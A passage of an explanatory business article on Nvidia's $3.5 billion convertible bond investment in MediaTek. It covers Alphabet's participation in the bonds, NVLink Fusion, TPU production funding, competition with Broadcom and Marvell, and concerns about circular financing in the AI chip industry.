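Alphabet did not disclose how much it bought. Nvidia's purchase left $400 million of bonds, and other international institutions bought some of those, so Alphabet must have invested less than $400 million. Even the full $400 million would convert into a stake of less than 0.2% in MediaTek.

Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, called the purchase an opportunity to invest in an excellent company, according to 台灣大紀元's *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*. Google also has a practical reason to want MediaTek well funded. Vahdat told reporters in Taipei on September 2 that Google has to design hardware two to three years ahead, and that it was discussing future generations with several Taiwanese partners (Focus Taiwan's *Google to expand Taiwan office space by 60% amid AI infrastructure push* (2026)). Its suppliers may therefore have to reserve materials and factory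 capacity long before they are paid for any chips.

Google may also depend on MediaTek for chips beyond the two TPU generations already linked to MediaTek. According to Asianet Newsable, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo believes Google chose MediaTek as the only development partner for Triggerfish, an upgraded TPU v9. Neither company has confirmed this.

Google and Nvidia compete, but both can benefit from a stronger MediaTek. Google needs its TPUs delivered on time, and Nvidia needs a partner for PC chips and a seller for NVLink Fusion. Their interests would conflict if MediaTek ran short of wafers or packaging and had to choose between TPUs and XPUs with NVLink, but more money to reserve capacity makes that shortage less likely.

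The bond also gives Nvidia a small hedge. If TPUs take sales from its GPUs, MediaTek's profits and share price should rise, making Nvidia's right to convert the bond into shares more valuable. KGI thinks the growth of the TPU business could make the deal highly profitable for Nvidia even as a purely financial investment.

### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia can now earn money from racks in which another company's chip does the main computing. Any estimate of this revenue is speculative without published prices or an announced order from a MediaTek customer.

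In GamesBeat's *Nvidia to invest $3.5B in MediaTek for AI edge-to-cloud computing*, Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy expects NVLink to become more of a standard and Nvidia to get "some revenue for every one of those XPUs," though he acknowledges that this applies only to customers who choose NVLink. In the same article, Ryan Shrout of Shrout Research argues that Nvidia can benefit even when it loses the sale of a design's main processor, and that this will be worth more than $3.5 billion over time.

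Shrout's prediction requires large volumes. If Nvidia made $2,000 of profit on the parts for each XPU, it would need to supply parts for 1.75 million XPUs, or about 24,300 racks of 72, to make $3.5 billion. But the investment can be worthwhile without earning that much, because Nvidia should get the $3.5 billion back. At the same profit per XPU, 350,000 XPUs would cover the $700 million of interest in the earlier example.

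These sums also assume that the XPUs do not replace Nvidia GPUs. Suppose Nvidia makes $20,000 of profit on a GPU and $4,000 on the parts for an XPU. It gains $4,000 if the customer would have built its own accelerator anyway, but makes $16,000 less if the customer would otherwise have bought a GPU. Nvidia therefore gains overall only if customers would have built more than 80% of the XPUs without NVLink Fusion.

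Nvidia probably expects most custom AI chips to be built anyway. *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* (Patrizio, 2026) interprets NVLink Fusion as Nvidia's way of working with the trend toward custom chips instead of fighting it. Each rack that uses NVLink also gives cable, cooling and server makers another reason to build for Nvidia's designs, which helps Nvidia sell its own GPU racks.

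Nvidia has made similar investments in other chip companies. Its $2 billion investment in Marvell came with an NVLink Fusion partnership, and its $5 billion investment in Intel, announced in 2025, came with a plan for Intel to build CPUs that use NVLink. With MediaTek, the total is $10.5 billion across three companies that can bring NVLink to chips Nvidia does not design.

The MediaTek deal also covers products other than XPUs. The companies committed to several more generations of RTX Spark and DGX Spark, the PC chips that combine an Nvidia GPU with MediaTek silicon. Shrout says this gives Windows computers with Arm processors a more durable future. MediaTek's Dimensity Auto chips for cars use Nvidia's graphics technology. These products already depend on MediaTek's engineers, so Nvidia would have had reasons to support MediaTek even without NVLink Fusion.

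### What MediaTek gains

#### Money for chips it has not yet sold

Nvidia and MediaTek did not state in their joint release what the bond money was for. KGI writes, without attributing the claim to MediaTek, that MediaTek will use it mainly to secure supplies, especially substrates for chip packages. KGI also infers that the supplies are for large-scale TPU production from 2027 to 2029. If KGI is right, much of Nvidia's money will help MediaTek build accelerators that compete with Nvidia's GPUs and do not use NVLink.

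At the end of 2025, MediaTek had about NT$248 billion ($7.8 billion) in cash and short-term investments and only about NT$11 billion in loans, according to KGI. But accelerators tie up far more money than phone chips. A designer has to pay for wafers, substrates and packaging before the customer pays for finished chips, and that bill grows as production increases.

KGI expects MediaTek's inventory to grow about sevenfold, from NT$67 billion at the end of 2025 to NT$487 billion at the end of 2028. It also expects working capital, mainly inventory and unpaid customer bills minus what MediaTek owes its suppliers, to increase by about $3.6 billion in 2026 and $11.4 billion in 2028. The bond would roughly cover the 2026 increase but only about a third of the 2028 increase. For 2028, KGI assumes that MediaTek makes half of Google's TPUs and has no serious production problems, so the actual need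 could be much smaller.

Borrowing without interest makes this growth cheaper. If MediaTek would otherwise have paid 4%, it saves $156 million a year on the $3.9 billion. Its shareholders bear a cost if the share price rises well above NT$4,513.75, because MediaTek would then have to issue shares for less than they were worth. That cost is modest because dilution is at most 1.67%.

MediaTek's shares rose far more than the size of the loan would justify. *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停* (林, 2026) reports that they opened at the daily limit on September 1. They closed at NT$4,315, adding about $20 billion to the company's value, five times the amount it had borrowed. Investors were probably responding to Nvidia's endorsement and the prospect of new customers as well as to the money.

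#### A rack to offer new customers

Customers who want a ready-made rack could reduce MediaTek's dependence on Google. KGI forecasts that custom accelerators could provide 67% of MediaTek's revenue in 2028, most of it from Google's TPUs, and expects Nvidia's involvement to diversify MediaTek's AI business. But MediaTek might earn less from each chip it designs for these customers than from a full custom design, because Nvidia would supply some of the circuits.

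MediaTek needs new customers because its rivals are also growing. In October 2026, DIGITIMES judged that Anthropic's growing demand for computing favored Broadcom over MediaTek. Broadcom has a longer record with large accelerators and has its own network switches. NVLink Fusion gives MediaTek a competing network to offer customers.

The platform gives MediaTek less of an advantage over Marvell, which also offers it. Marvell also has a large agreement with Google. TrendForce reports that Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 58.97 million Marvell shares. Most of them become usable in 240 steps, one for every $500 million of revenue from custom products through fiscal 2033, or $120 billion for all 240. Google is therefore supporting at least two competing chip designers, and its bond purchase does not secure MediaTek's position there.

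### Whether Nvidia's money depends on NVLink

Nvidia and MediaTek announced the investment and the adoption of NVLink Fusion on the same day but did not say that either was a condition of the other. MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, said only that the investment "strengthens a collaboration" that covers data centers, PCs and cars. Press reports nevertheless often describe the two as a trade. Patrizio writes that MediaTek will adopt the technology "in return" for the bond purchase, and Rooprai (2026), in *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds*, describes the adoption as part of the deal.

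The bond's terms probably do not include a promise to use NVLink, because Alphabet and other investors bought the same bonds. Nvidia and MediaTek could have made such a promise in a separate, unpublished contract. MediaTek had already joined NVLink Fusion in 2025, so it did not need this money to take part. Most likely, the companies negotiated the investment and the larger partnership together but did not tie repayment or conversion to the number of XPUs that use NVLink.

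Under the Marvell warrants, Google receives more rights as Marvell's custom-chip revenue grows. Neither Nvidia nor MediaTek has disclosed a similar link between the bond and chip sales. As far as the published terms show, Nvidia would have the same right to repayment or shares even if MediaTek never sold an XPU with NVLink.

### Objections to the investment

The main public criticism concerns circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to companies that then spend it on the supplier's products. Those sales can look like independent demand even though the supplier has partly paid for them. Rooprai reports that the MediaTek deal could add to investors' growing concern about this practice in the AI industry.

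The concern about circular financing applies less to MediaTek than to a cloud company that borrows from Nvidia to buy its GPUs. If KGI is right about the substrates, most of the money will go to other suppliers. The arrangement would become more circular if MediaTek used the money to buy NVLink Fusion chiplets in advance or to subsidize customers who chose them, but neither company has announced such a plan.

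As of early December 2026, no regulator or MediaTek customer is known to have objected publicly. The small stake gives competition authorities little reason to treat the purchase as a takeover, and MediaTek's largest accelerator customer bought the same bonds. A future customer might still ask whether MediaTek would recommend NVLink over UALink or Ethernet because of its ties to Nvidia.
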